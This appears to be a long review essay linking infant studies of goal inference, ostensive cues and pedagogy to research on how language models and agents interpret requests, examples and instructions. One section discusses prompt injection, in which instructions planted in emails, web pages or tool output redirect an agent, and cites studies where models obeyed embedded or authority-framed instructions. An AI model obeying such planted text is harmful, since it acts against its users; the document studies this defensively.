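Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants, unlike the networks, expect efficient movement even from a shape that has taken detours for no reason. The evidence is thin, because the infants' looking times in that task did not differ significantly, and the conclusion depends on the lack of a clear difference between that task and the one with the efficient shape. In the other three tasks, the infants showed no clear expectations.

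These results are dated for AI because the networks were small and specialised. Hein and Diepold tested a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers*. It matched the infants more closely but tended to exploit peculiarities of the training animations. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) instead describes a Bayesian model built for these tasks. There appear to be no published results for a language model from 2025 or 2026, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether current systems share the infants' expectations. Other tests have required newer systems to infer people's goals, and some of these include instructions as well as movements.

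### Working backwards from words and movements

Planning finds actions that will achieve a goal, and inverse planning works backwards from actions to the goal that would make them sensible. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) extended this to instructions. Its system, CLIPS, helps a player who has to reach one of four coloured gems in a maze. Many of the gems are behind locked doors, and each door opens with a key of the same colour.

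CLIPS assumes that the player has a plan for both of them but mentions only part of it. For each gem, it computes a low-cost way for the two to fetch it together. It then estimates how likely the player would be to make the observed moves under that plan, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the player would be to say those words. As in the battery example, it multiplies these likelihoods by the prior to get the probability that the player wants each gem. It then chooses the help with the lowest expected cost across the possible gems.

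If the player asks for "the red key" when there are three, CLIPS infers which gem the player wants from where the player has been heading, and fetches the key that opens the way to it. An assistant that considers only the words may fetch any of the three. In another problem, the player asks for one red key but needs two to get through, and CLIPS brings both. When it can't tell which of two gems the player wants, it can unlock a door that leads to both.

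An assistant that watches someone before helping might conclude that the person never needed help if it treated its own inactivity as part of that person's plan. CLIPS avoids this mistake by basing its inferences only on what the player does and says.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with 100 people and several other methods on 30 problems:

| Who or what interpreted the request | Probability given to the right gem | Share of the right keys and doors chosen |
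|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| CLIPS with the words only | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS with the movements only | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Literal reading of the words | not measured | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.37 |

With four gems, random guessing would give 0.25. The movements help little by themselves but a good deal when combined with the words. GPT-4V is long out of date, and its low score may reflect trouble reading a maze more than trouble understanding people.

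CLIPS has an easier task than most assistants. It considers every possible goal, which is practical when the goals are four gems but not when they include everything a person might want from a computer. It can't ask the player questions, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest adding that ability.

Somebody also has to describe the rules of the maze to CLIPS in code. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash write that description from ordinary instructions and pictures. A separate program then did the inverse planning. This combination matched people's judgments about a character's goals and beliefs more closely than OpenAI's larger o3 model did. Gemini did significantly worse than the combination when it had to infer the goals and beliefs itself from the same description.

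In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tested a method that works entirely in words. A language model writes four guesses about what a character is thinking, rates how well each explains the character's next action, and drops the poor ones. This raised GPT-4o's score on one set of stories about beliefs from about 60% to 76%. But on questions about what a character was trying to get, all four models tested did worse with the method alone than without it. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 43% to 28%. Beliefs and goals evidently need separate scores, and the goal scores are better evidence of how well a model will interpret a request.

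### What models can do on paper

Pragmatics is the study of how listeners get from a speaker's words to what the speaker means on a particular occasion. In November 2026, Cao, Korhonen and Liu published tests of this ability, in English and Chinese, in *PILAPS*. One part covers indirect speech, such as saying that the kitchen is a bit warm to get somebody to open a window. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the right interpretation 97% of the time in English and 100% in Chinese, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still reports that models score well below people overall in pragmatics, but it cites a study from 2024. That description is out of date for the best models on short, invented scenes like the kitchen example.

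Cao and colleagues also tested the models on dialogue from television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese, which was harder than the invented scenes. Both parts include questions about remarks that deliberately break a rule of conversation, such as an irrelevant reply meant to dodge a question. In English, Gemini scored 98% on these questions in the invented scenes and 87% in the comedy dialogue. Across the eight models tested, the average fell from 68% to 53%. The models' mistakes on the dialogue were more often literal interpretations than people's mistakes were. Telling the models to think about the speaker's state of mind reduced the share of their mistakes that were literal, while telling them only to reason step by step increased it slightly.

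*Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) compared models with children more directly. In a 1996 study, eight children of about six or seven had to say which of two puppets gave a silly answer to a question. Asked how it prefers its tea, for example, one puppet says "with milk" and the other "in a cup". The children caught every untrue or irrelevant answer but only 58% of those that, like "in a cup", told the listener too little. The 2025 paper tested whether models rated the sensible answer as more probable. Models trained on roughly as much language as a child might encounter got between 50% and 70% right overall, where guessing would give 50%. A somewhat larger model trained on far more text, OLMo-1B, reached 79%. It did better than the children at spotting uninformative answers and worse at spotting rude ones. These comparisons are rough, because there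 were only eight children and the models did a different task. All the models are also tiny by current standards.

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that researchers disagree about whether models have it partly because they mean different things by it. Some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others ask whether it reaches them in the same way. Psychologists sometimes test whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror by putting a red dot on its forehead and seeing whether it touches the dot. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass this test without recognising itself.

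Similarly, a model might fetch the far battery only because far objects are usually the right answer in such puzzles. How the model reaches its answer matters to a user mainly when the situation changes. If the adult is holding a basket, the model should be less confident that she wants the far battery, but a model that relies on the familiar answer won't adjust. Kim and colleagues found something like this in o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, which answered questions about characters' beliefs as though nearly every story contained a trick. At its highest setting, it correctly answered 99.5% of questions about characters with false beliefs but only 28.5% of those about characters with true beliefs.

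### Whether the answer carries over to action

An infant in the battery study showed her understanding by fetching something, whereas most tests of models require only answers to questions. *SimpleToM* (2024) went further, testing first whether a model can tell what a character knows and then whether it can predict what the character will do. Suppose a man in a story buys a sealed carton of milk without knowing that it has gone off. A model may correctly answer that he doesn't know this but then wrongly predict that he will put the carton back.

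Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave these questions to three small open models. Llama 3.1 8B was right about what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers. A reminder about the character's state of mind raised the figure to 63.2%. The model evidently had the information it needed but often failed to use it unprompted. However, predicting a character's behaviour is still answering a written question, so the study didn't test how the model itself acts.

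In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) had models control characters in a simulated house. Each character knows things the others don't, and can enter only some rooms and send only a few messages. To finish a task, the models have to tell the right partner the right thing in time. Afterwards, each model answers questions about what the other characters know. Juneja and colleagues first checked that models could complete each task when every character had all the information, so failures shouldn't come simply from being unable to do basic actions such as opening a fridge.

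On the harder half of the tasks, seven leading models answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, but none completed more than about 8% of the tasks in a typical run. No model completed the same task in all three attempts. In one failure, a character knew which cabinet its partners were looking for but told them only after they had put the object on the wrong one.

Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what their partners know but can't reliably use it. This looks too general given their results for the other half of the tasks, where Gemini Flash completed 42.5% of the tasks and answered 27.5% of the questions, while GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. The harder tasks came from a generator that worked mostly from examples leading models had already failed, which partly explains the low scores for action on those tasks. Riemer and colleagues had already reported in *Position*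 (2024) that, in simple games, a model can be good at predicting its partner and bad at responding to it, or the reverse. A model's answers to questions are therefore a poor guide to what it will do, though they don't always overstate its ability.

Asking a model to think harder about its partner may not help either. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 vision-language models in 200 trials each and found that telling them how deeply to reason about one another's beliefs did not reliably change how they coordinated. Most models did not give coherent non-verbal signals, and their partners failed to act on the signals that were given.

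These tests involve coordinating with partners, which is harder than fetching one of two objects. An experimenter could bring the battery study closer to office work. Suppose a user has one version of a report open on her screen, and a second version with the same name is in a folder that only the agent can open. She writes "send me the report". If the agent knows about the folder, it has some reason to think she means the second version. In a matched case, she can open neither version, so the agent no longer has that reason. The experimenter could ask a model which version she wants and separately have it send one.

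The results on indirect speech suggest that a leading model would answer the question well if the description included who could open each file. As an agent, it would have to look this up first, and it might just send the first file with the right name. That mistake would come from a lack of information, which the experimenter could check by showing the agent the permissions. If the agent then answered correctly but still sent the wrong version, the problem would be in acting on the inference.

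Even a perfect agent shouldn't be too confident about which version the user wants. People ask assistants for things they could easily do themselves, much as parents ask toddlers for blocks, and they often use an assistant to avoid having to look for the file. If the user would be equally likely to ask for either version, her request gives no evidence about which one she wants, and the agent's probabilities should stay the same.

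## The forehead-lamp study and knowing when one is being addressed

An adult's full hands explained a request for help in the battery study and an odd action in an older experiment. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) had 14-month-olds watch a woman who had pretended to be cold and wrapped herself in a blanket. She leaned forward and lit a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her holding the blanket closed with both hands, while others saw it hanging from her shoulders with her hands free.

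A week later the infants had a turn with the lamp. Nine of the 13 who had seen her with free hands (69%) pressed it with their heads, but only three of the 14 who had seen her with full hands (21%) did. All of them also pressed the lamp by hand. Gergely and his colleagues concluded that infants judge whether an action makes sense. A woman with full hands has to use her head, but an infant with free hands doesn't. If the woman could have used her hands and chose not to, perhaps the head has some advantage.

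Two of the three experimenters later criticized this explanation. In a follow-up paper, *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely object that it could not be proved wrong, because it counted both copying and not copying as signs that infants prefer efficient actions. It also didn't explain why infants went on to try the awkward method when they had usually already pressed the lamp by hand, which was easier.

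### The same lamp without eye contact

The new explanation was that the woman had been showing the infants something. Király and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with and without signs that she was addressing the infants. For half of the 69 infants, she sat across a table, called the infant's name and made eye contact between demonstrations. For the other half, she came into the room without looking at the infant, who was playing on the floor with a parent. She used a buzzer to get the infant's attention, and she could tell from a hidden light when the infant was watching. All the infants had their turn with the lamp ten minutes later.

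| Infants who used their heads | Woman's hands free | Woman's hands full |
|---|---|---|
| She addressed the infant | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| She ignored the infant | 5 of 17 (29%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |

The original result came back when she addressed the infants but disappeared when she ignored them, leaving a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance.

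Király and colleagues conclude that infants copied the arbitrary action only when someone was communicating with them. Their data don't support the "only". Thirteen of the 35 infants the demonstrator ignored used their heads, and in an earlier experiment by Meltzoff no infant did so without having seen it done. Infants copied her almost as often when she ignored them (37%) as when she addressed them (44%). The two groups differed in which demonstration they copied. But even among infants who saw her with free hands, where 11 of the 17 she addressed used their heads and 5 of the 17 she ignored did, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

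A second experiment gives stronger evidence about why infants copy. After a week, half of the infants used their heads even though the woman was not there to see it, so they weren't simply trying to please her. When she stopped two centimetres short of the lamp and it stayed dark, only one infant in 14 copied her despite the eye contact, so being addressed evidently doesn't make infants copy just any action.

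Heyes (2016) points out in *Born Pupils?* that the infants the woman ignored also differed from the others in other ways. They watched from two metres away, about twice as far as the others, and they had to move from the floor to the table for the test. Changes of setting are known to reduce imitation in infants. They looked towards the woman for about as long as the others did, but they may not have seen her head as clearly.

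The blanket may also have distracted the infants. Heyes describes an experiment by Beisert and others (2012) in which the woman was wrapped up while she played with the infants beforehand. Once they were used to the sight, they copied her as often when her hands were full as when they were free. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* presents distraction as a much simpler explanation of the original result. Király and colleagues reply that the blanket was the same whether or not she addressed the infants, but made a difference only when she did. That is a fair point, although the blanket may be less distracting from across the room than from across the table.

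### What natural pedagogy claims

The follow-up was a test of a broader theory. Much of what children must learn makes no obvious sense to them, such as eating with forks when hands work well. A child who copied only what looked efficient would never learn it. In *Natural pedagogy*, Csibra and Gergely propose that humans evolved a way of passing on such knowledge, and that infants are ready to receive it. Infants notice ostensive cues, expect the message that follows to refer to something, and look for what it refers to. They also assume that what they learn holds generally, so showing them how to open one milk carton teaches them how to open others.

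Knowing that they are being taught should also help infants decide which part of a demonstration matters. In one experiment that Csibra and Gergely describe, an adult made a toy mouse hop across a table into a house. Children usually just put the mouse in the house, but they were more likely to make it hop if the adult had first told them that the mouse lived there. They already knew where the mouse was going, so the hopping must have been what the adult wanted to show them.

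The most far-reaching claim is that children treat what an adult communicates to them as general knowledge. If an adult makes a disgusted face at an object while addressing an 18-month-old, the child tends to expect other people to dislike the object too, whereas a child who merely sees her make the face treats it as her own taste.

### Eye contact or a shiver

The best-known evidence that infants look for what a message is about comes from a 2008 study by Senju and Csibra. Six-month-olds watched videos of a woman turning to one of two objects. They tended to look at the same object if she had first made eye contact or spoken in the sing-song voice that adults use with babies. They didn't if a cartoon had covered her face or she had spoken as she would to an adult.

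Eye contact may lead infants to follow an adult's gaze only because it gets their attention. In *Is ostension any more than attention?*, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) showed 22 six-month-olds videos of a woman who did one of several things before turning to an object. In some videos she looked at the infant, and in others she shivered while looking down. The infants followed her gaze in both cases, but not when she had looked down without shivering. The researchers concluded that a central claim of natural pedagogy is false.

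Csibra, Hernik and colleagues replied in *For the record* that the published effect sizes were more than twice what they should have been, and noted that the study had used a lenient statistical test. With the stricter test from 2008, the eye-contact result is still significant and the shivering result narrowly isn't. But the infants responded about as strongly to the shiver as to the eye contact, so it would be odd to accept one result and dismiss the other.

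Other parts of the reply are stronger. Each infant saw every kind of video, so the effect of eye contact could have carried over to the next video. The infants also looked at the woman's face for at least a quarter of a second less when she did nothing, so they may have missed her starting to turn. Csibra and colleagues also object that "attention" explains little if the only evidence for it is that infants followed the woman's gaze.

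In 2018, Gredebäck, Astor and Fawcett avoided the carry-over problem by showing different videos to different infants. The 94 six-month-olds they tested again followed gaze both with and without signs of communication, so it is hard to argue that infants this age follow gaze only when someone addresses them.

Hernik and Broesch (2019), in *Infant gaze following depends on communicative signals*, found that infants of five to seven months in Vanuatu followed gaze after speech meant for babies but not after speech meant for adults. This is good evidence that the 2008 result was not limited to Western families. It doesn't settle why the speech works, since a high, lively voice also gets a baby's attention. Heyes suspects that infants simply like high-pitched speech, and that they learn to follow gaze because there is usually something interesting where the other person is looking. Adult dogs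 follow gaze in much the same conditions, and they could have learned this by living with people.

The evidence that a message makes infants expect something in particular is better at 12 months. Petzold et al. (2019) measured infants' pupils, which widen when they are surprised. After an adult pointed to a hidden place, the infants seemed surprised to find it empty. They did not seem surprised when a cue had drawn their attention there without communicating anything. Eight-month-olds did not seem surprised even after pointing, so the expectation may develop over the first year.

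### What infants remember about an object

The claim about general knowledge relied heavily on another 2008 study, by Yoon, Johnson and Csibra. Nine-month-olds watched a woman either greet them and point at an object, or ignore them and reach for it. Screens then hid the object, and when they opened, it had sometimes moved or been swapped for another. Infants she had greeted looked longer when the object had been swapped, and those she had ignored looked longer when it had moved. This fits the theory well, because an object's appearance, unlike its location, helps you recognise others of its kind.

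Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues tried twice to repeat this in *Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, publishing their plans in advance. In the first attempt, infants looked longer at a new object whether or not the woman had greeted them, though only on one of the two measures. Csibra then pointed out differences from the original, including a hiding time that the 2008 paper had misreported as five seconds instead of three. The second attempt corrected these differences and found no effect on memory. The data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

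The method also excludes most of the infants tested. The second attempt tested 79 infants and analysed 24, mostly because the others had looked away or become fussy. The original study had excluded 57%. Silverstein and colleagues acknowledge that the true effect may be smaller than the 2008 study suggested, or that the method may measure infants' memory poorly. Either way, one of the theory's boldest claims has lost its main support. *Evaluating the replicability and specificity of evidence for natural pedagogy theory* (Silverstein, 2020) also reports that infants preferred to pass on simple actions rather than the ones an adult had taught them.

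A more modest version of the theory has held up better. Okumura (2021), in *業績説明書*, a summary of research published in Japanese, describes an experiment with 140 nine-month-olds. Both ostensive cues and merely eye-catching ones made the infants more likely to follow an adult's gaze, but the eye-catching cues weren't enough for them to learn properly about the object. Okumura says this settles the dispute, but one experiment is unlikely to do that. *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a 2021 review, found few studies that made this comparison, and their results were inconsistent. Still, *The development of social learning*, a 2024 review, lists several experiments in which infants imitated more when the adult addressed them. Being addressed probably helps infants learn, but it is much less certain that it tells them what kind of thing they are learning.

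### How a model knows who is speaking

A language model can't make eye contact, but it gets more explicit cues from role markers. The model receives a conversation as one long sequence of text, and the software that runs it inserts these markers to show where each message begins and whether it comes from the company, the user, a tool or the model itself. Developers train the model to treat messages differently depending on their source.

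This matters most for agents, which read a lot of text that isn't addressed to them. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her email, and one message contains the sentence "Please send me the budget by Friday." The request is clear, but a colleague wrote it to the user. The agent should mention the request in the summary and should not send the budget.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives rules for such cases by ranking instructions according to where they come from:

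| Level | Whose instructions | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's most basic rules | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI's other fixed rules | OpenAI, but not developers or users |
| Developer | The business that builds a product on the model | OpenAI |
| User | The person using the product | OpenAI and the developer |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, such as on tone | Developers and users, even by implication |

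Quoted text, attached files, web pages and tool results have no authority by default. The model should treat any instruction in them as information about what the text contains. A user can give them authority, for example by asking the model to follow the steps in an attached manual.

A model can't always identify its instructions from role markers alone. If a user pastes a colleague's email into her own message, all of it is marked as hers. The model then has to use quotation marks, layout and meaning to work out which words are her instructions and which are only material for the task.

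### How well models keep the two apart

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, tested this with a design similar to the lamp follow-up. They put the same small extra request either among the model's instructions or in the text it was supposed to work on. A model scored only if it carried out the request in the instructions and left it alone in the text, so ignoring every extra request earned no credit. None of the models did well. Rewording the prompt and further training either helped little or made the models less useful.

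*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 3,538 examples to test how models handle conflicts between instructions of different rank. Every model did much worse when instructions conflicted. The best open model resolved 48% of the conflicts correctly.

Models may also judge authority by the wrong cues. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of conflicting instructions about simple matters such as format. The models did not reliably follow the instruction in the system message, which is supposed to outrank the user's. Describing an instruction as coming from an authority or an expert, or as what most people want, had more influence. A model learns from ordinary writing that people defer to experts and bosses. It learns what the system and user labels mean only later, from much less training.

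These models are old, and targeted training helps. OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports that training GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between instructions raised its average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. That is a large improvement, but an agent that reads hundreds of pages a day would still have many chances to go wrong, especially if someone wrote those pages to mislead it.

When the role markers are present, a model that obeys instructions on a web page has information about where those instructions came from. These tests score only what the model does, so they can't show whether it failed to connect the marker with the rule or knew that the page had no authority and followed it anyway. If it knew, explaining the rules further would probably help little, and it might be better to require the user's approval before the agent acts on anything it has read.

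### Being addressed is not being instructed

Children have to work out separately whether a speaker is right or is entitled to give them orders, because an ostensive cue doesn't establish either. The infants in the lamp study were learning how a lamp works, not obeying anyone.

Infants can usually trust whoever addresses them, because the adults who look into their eyes and call their names tend to be parents and other people who wish them well. Csibra and Gergely's theory depends on this goodwill. An agent on the internet can't count on it, because anyone can put up a page addressed to AI assistants. Such a page deserves no more obedience than any other page. If anything, it deserves more suspicion, since honest authors mostly write for people.

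An agent can also make the opposite mistake and ignore every instruction it comes across. Suppose it is running a program for a user and gets an error message with an instruction to install a missing component. The message comes from a tool and has no authority, but the user may want the component installed, and an agent that ignored the message would be stuck. The agent has to treat the message as advice and decide whether following it falls within what the user asked for. A role marker can't settle that, because it shows only where the message came from, not whether following it would help.

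## The four-function toy and learning from what a teacher leaves out

The infants in the lamp study learned from what an adult did, but when an adult is teaching, a child can also learn from what the adult doesn't do. If a friend who knows a town well tells you about one good restaurant near the station, you may reasonably suppose it's the only good one there. You couldn't suppose that if you had just happened to walk past it on your way from the train.

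In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) tested whether preschool children make this distinction. They built a toy with four hidden functions out of coloured plastic pipes. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak, a button inside a blue tube turned on a light, a yellow pad played notes, and mirrors in a black tube showed children their faces reversed.

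The 85 children, mostly aged four and five, were visitors to a science museum. The experimenter told 25 of them, "I'm going to show you how my toy works". She pulled out the tube, said "This is how my toy works!" and pulled it out again. Another 20 got the same lesson, but she broke off immediately afterwards, saying she had forgotten to write something down. With 20 more, she pretended that she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. She showed the last 20 the toy without making it squeak. She invited all of the children to figure out how the toy worked and left them to play.

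| What the child saw | Time spent playing | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full lesson | 119 seconds | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 seconds | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accident | 133 seconds | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 seconds | 6.15 | not compared | 1.15 |

The statistical test compared the children who got the full lesson with all the other groups combined. The difference was significant on every measure, but this doesn't mean the other groups behaved alike. Children who saw the accident stopped playing almost as soon as the taught children did, though they had tried more things by then. In the first minute, they tried 4.9 kinds of action, compared with 3.2 for the taught children.

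The interrupted lesson is the most useful comparison because the children in that group also heard "This is how my toy works!", which might by itself suggest that squeaking is all the toy does. They received the same friendly attention too, but they had no reason to think that the teacher had finished.

A second experiment tested 64 other children. Those who had the lesson themselves went on to find 0.50 of the other functions on average, compared with 0.75 for those who watched the experimenter teach another child, 1.31 for those who watched her teach their own parent, and 1.00 for those who saw her squeak the toy for her own enjoyment. So a lesson for another child limited exploration much as a direct lesson did, while a lesson for a parent didn't. This makes sense if children assume that a teacher chooses what to show based on what the learner already knows. Another child probably knows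 about as little as they do, but a parent might not need to be told about the light.

Children may have paid less attention when the learner was their parent. Bonawitz and colleagues can't rule this out, though these children learned to work the squeaker just as well. If the researchers' own explanation is right, ostensive cues aren't necessary for this kind of inference, because children who overheard a lesson made it without any cues directed at them. Nor are the cues sufficient, since children in the interrupted lesson received plenty and didn't make the inference.

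### Whether the effect holds up

Two members of the original team helped repeat the experiment with younger children. Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, gave 77 American two-year-olds a felt toy with a beeper and three other functions. Children who were taught spent 66% of their playtime on the beeper, compared with 48% after an interrupted lesson and 47% after an accident.

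The researchers then tested 66 children from a large American city and from Yucatec Mayan villages in Mexico, where adults seldom teach small children directly. Some had a lesson, and others saw the experimenter press the beeper while talking on the phone. The lesson reduced the number of different actions the children tried in both places, from 5.4 to 4.2 among the Mayan children and from 5.5 to 2.9 among the Americans, so this response evidently doesn't come from going to school.

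A separate team in Hungary tested 148 preschoolers with a new toy. Zsoldos and Király (2025) report in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* that taught children found an average of 0.72 other functions, the same as in the original study, and that children in the interrupted lesson found 1.34. Their planned comparison of the taught children with the other experimental groups narrowly missed the stricter threshold they had set because they were testing two predictions. But the taught children found significantly fewer functions than children who had seen no demonstration. The effect looks real, though it amounts to roughly half a function per child.

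Zsoldos and Király also let some children find the first function themselves. The experimenter then took the toy away for a moment and said, "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" These children didn't explore significantly less than those left alone from the start. Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploration can go together. The result also fits the idea that children consider who picked the example, since these children had found the function themselves and had little reason to wonder why the adult hadn't shown them another.

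It is less clear what a taught child concludes. She may think that the toy does nothing else, that nothing else it does is much fun, or that she isn't supposed to play with it in any other way. Shneidman and colleagues describe work by Gweon and others that favours the first explanation for children aged four and over. The children rated a teacher lower if he had shown them only one function of a toy that turned out to have four. When he then showed them one function of another toy, they explored it more than children whose teacher had left nothing out.

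### Choosing examples for a learner

Pedagogical sampling is the choice of examples by a helpful teacher to make a learner reach the right idea. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the usual formula:

Teacher(example | idea) = Learner(idea | example)^α ÷ Σ Learner(idea | any possible example)^α

The left side is the probability that a teacher with a certain idea in mind will give a certain example. The top of the right side is how strongly that example would make the learner believe the idea, and the bottom adds up the same quantity for every example the teacher could have given. The number α measures how choosy the teacher is. At 0 she picks at random, at 1 in proportion to how well each example works, and at very high values she always picks the best one.

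Ho and colleagues illustrate this with a teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" and could show either {2, 2, 2} or {2, 18, 202}. Someone drawing three even numbers at random, and putting each back before the next draw, would be equally likely to get either sequence. But a learner who saw the first would probably think the idea was "the number 2".

To put numbers on this, suppose that the numbers run from 1 to 202 and that the learner starts out thinking three ideas equally likely. I​f she believes that the examples are random draws, Bayes' rule gives her these beliefs, with a third possible set added for comparison:

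| Examples | Only the number 2 | Even numbers | Any whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | almost 100% | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 8 million |
| 2, 18, 202 | 0% | 89% | 11% |
| 3, 18, 202 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 89% comes from the sizes of the groups. There are 101 even numbers and 202 whole numbers, so any particular even number is twice as likely to come up if the draw includes only even ones. Over three draws, that makes "even numbers" eight times as likely as "any whole number".

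A teacher who means "even numbers" will compare the figures in that column and show 2, 18, 202 practically every time. A teacher who means "any whole number" and has an α of 1 will show 3, 18, 202 nine times in ten and 2, 18, 202 once in ten. A learner who knows that a teacher chose 2, 18, 202 can therefore be 91% sure of "even numbers", up from 89%. With an α of 2, she can be 99% sure. Her confidence rises because the teacher could have included an odd number and didn't.

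### Two ways to be wrong

The same reasoning has a larger effect with the toy. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy only squeaks or that it does other things too. An accidental squeak could happen just as easily in either case, so she should stay at 50%. A good teacher would show her only the squeak if that were all there was, but would do so perhaps one time in ten if there were more. After a full lesson, she should be 91% sure that she has seen everything. (The one in ten is invented.)

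A child who mistakes an accident for a lesson will become 91% sure, without good reason, that the toy has no other functions, and will stop looking. The opposite mistake, treating a careful lesson as an accident, leaves the child at 50% and wasting time on a search for functions that probably aren't there. The taught children in the experiment reasoned well and made neither mistake, but they still missed functions because the experimenter was deliberately hiding three from them.

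Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which of the two mistakes is worse for a machine. In their example, a robot watches someone walk along the pavement and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. A person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to use either if both are allowed, so seeing her on the pavement raises the probability that grass is forbidden only from 50% to 67%. A person who is teaching the robot would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, so seeing her on the pavement makes the robot certain that grass is forbidden.

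Milli and Dragan call a robot that assumes people are just doing the task *literal*, and one that assumes they are teaching *pedagogic*. They prove that the four possible pairings rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. A person who is teaching, with a pedagogic robot
2. A person who is teaching, with a literal robot
3. A person who is just doing the task, with a literal robot
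4. A person who is just doing the task, with a pedagogic robot

The proof starts from the fact that each robot is the best possible match for the person it assumes, which puts the first pairing above the second and the third above the fourth. The second is at least as good as the third because the teacher adjusts her behaviour to help a literal robot, and by assumption this doesn't make things worse.

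The two mistaken pairings rank second and fourth, so Milli and Dragan conclude that taking a literal person for a teacher is the worse mistake. It does leave the pair with the lower score, but it doesn't necessarily lose more points than the other mistake. If the four pairings scored 10, 5, 4 and 3, treating a teacher literally would lose five points and treating a literal person as a teacher would lose only one. The literal robot's worst pairing still ranks above the other robot's worst, which is a good reason to prefer the literal robot when nobody knows how people will behave.

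Their data favour the literal robot more strongly. They used recordings that Ho and colleagues had made of 60 people crossing a grid of coloured tiles, where each of three colours was either safe or carried a points penalty. Some people were just playing. Others knew a learner would watch them, and they took detours across safe colours or even walked in loops. The robots had to work out which colours were safe. As expected, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who were just playing. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, but that difference was not statistically significant.

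One reason is that people asked to teach don't always do it the way the formula predicts. The teaching model was the better description of only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%. That would still have beaten the literal robot, so people must also differ from the model in other ways.

Careful teaching helps even a learner that doesn't recognise it as teaching. Ho and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm, which assumes the person it watches is simply doing a task, learned more from people who were demonstrating the task than from people who were playing.

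### Examples in a prompt

People often give a language model examples of what they want. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a model to answer complaints and pastes in three of her old replies, all offering refunds. If she picked them to show her policy, the model should offer refunds too. If she just copied her three most recent replies after a week of broken parcels, a model that follows their example could give away a lot of her money. Even if she refunds only half of all complaints, three replies in a row will all offer refunds by chance one time in eight.

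Researchers have tested part of this with a game in which a computer program produces some numbers and the player guesses which others it might produce. After seeing 2, 16 and 4, people tend to think of powers of 2, though all three numbers are also even. There are seven powers of 2 up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so random draws from the powers of 2 are about 364 times as likely to produce those three numbers as random draws from the even numbers. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) found no strong sign that five models, including GPT-4o, took such coincidences into account when simply asked.

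The models did better when the prompt listed each number's properties, such as being even or a perfect square, and GPT-4o then came close to human answers. A model's knowledge of these properties didn't predict its performance, so ignorance of them doesn't seem to explain the earlier failures. The models apparently had the facts but didn't consider the possible rules until the prompt set them out.

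In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) found a different problem in OpenAI's o1-mini. When shown a single number such as 15, people guessed that nearby numbers or other multiples of 5 might belong with it, but o1-mini mostly accepted only the number itself. With four examples, it matched the predictions of a Bayesian model about as closely as people did. With one example, it behaved like the learner who sees {2, 2, 2} and decides that the idea is "the number 2".

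So some models inferred too little from a set of examples, and another inferred too much from a single one. All these models are old, and neither study told them that a person had chosen the examples to teach them something.

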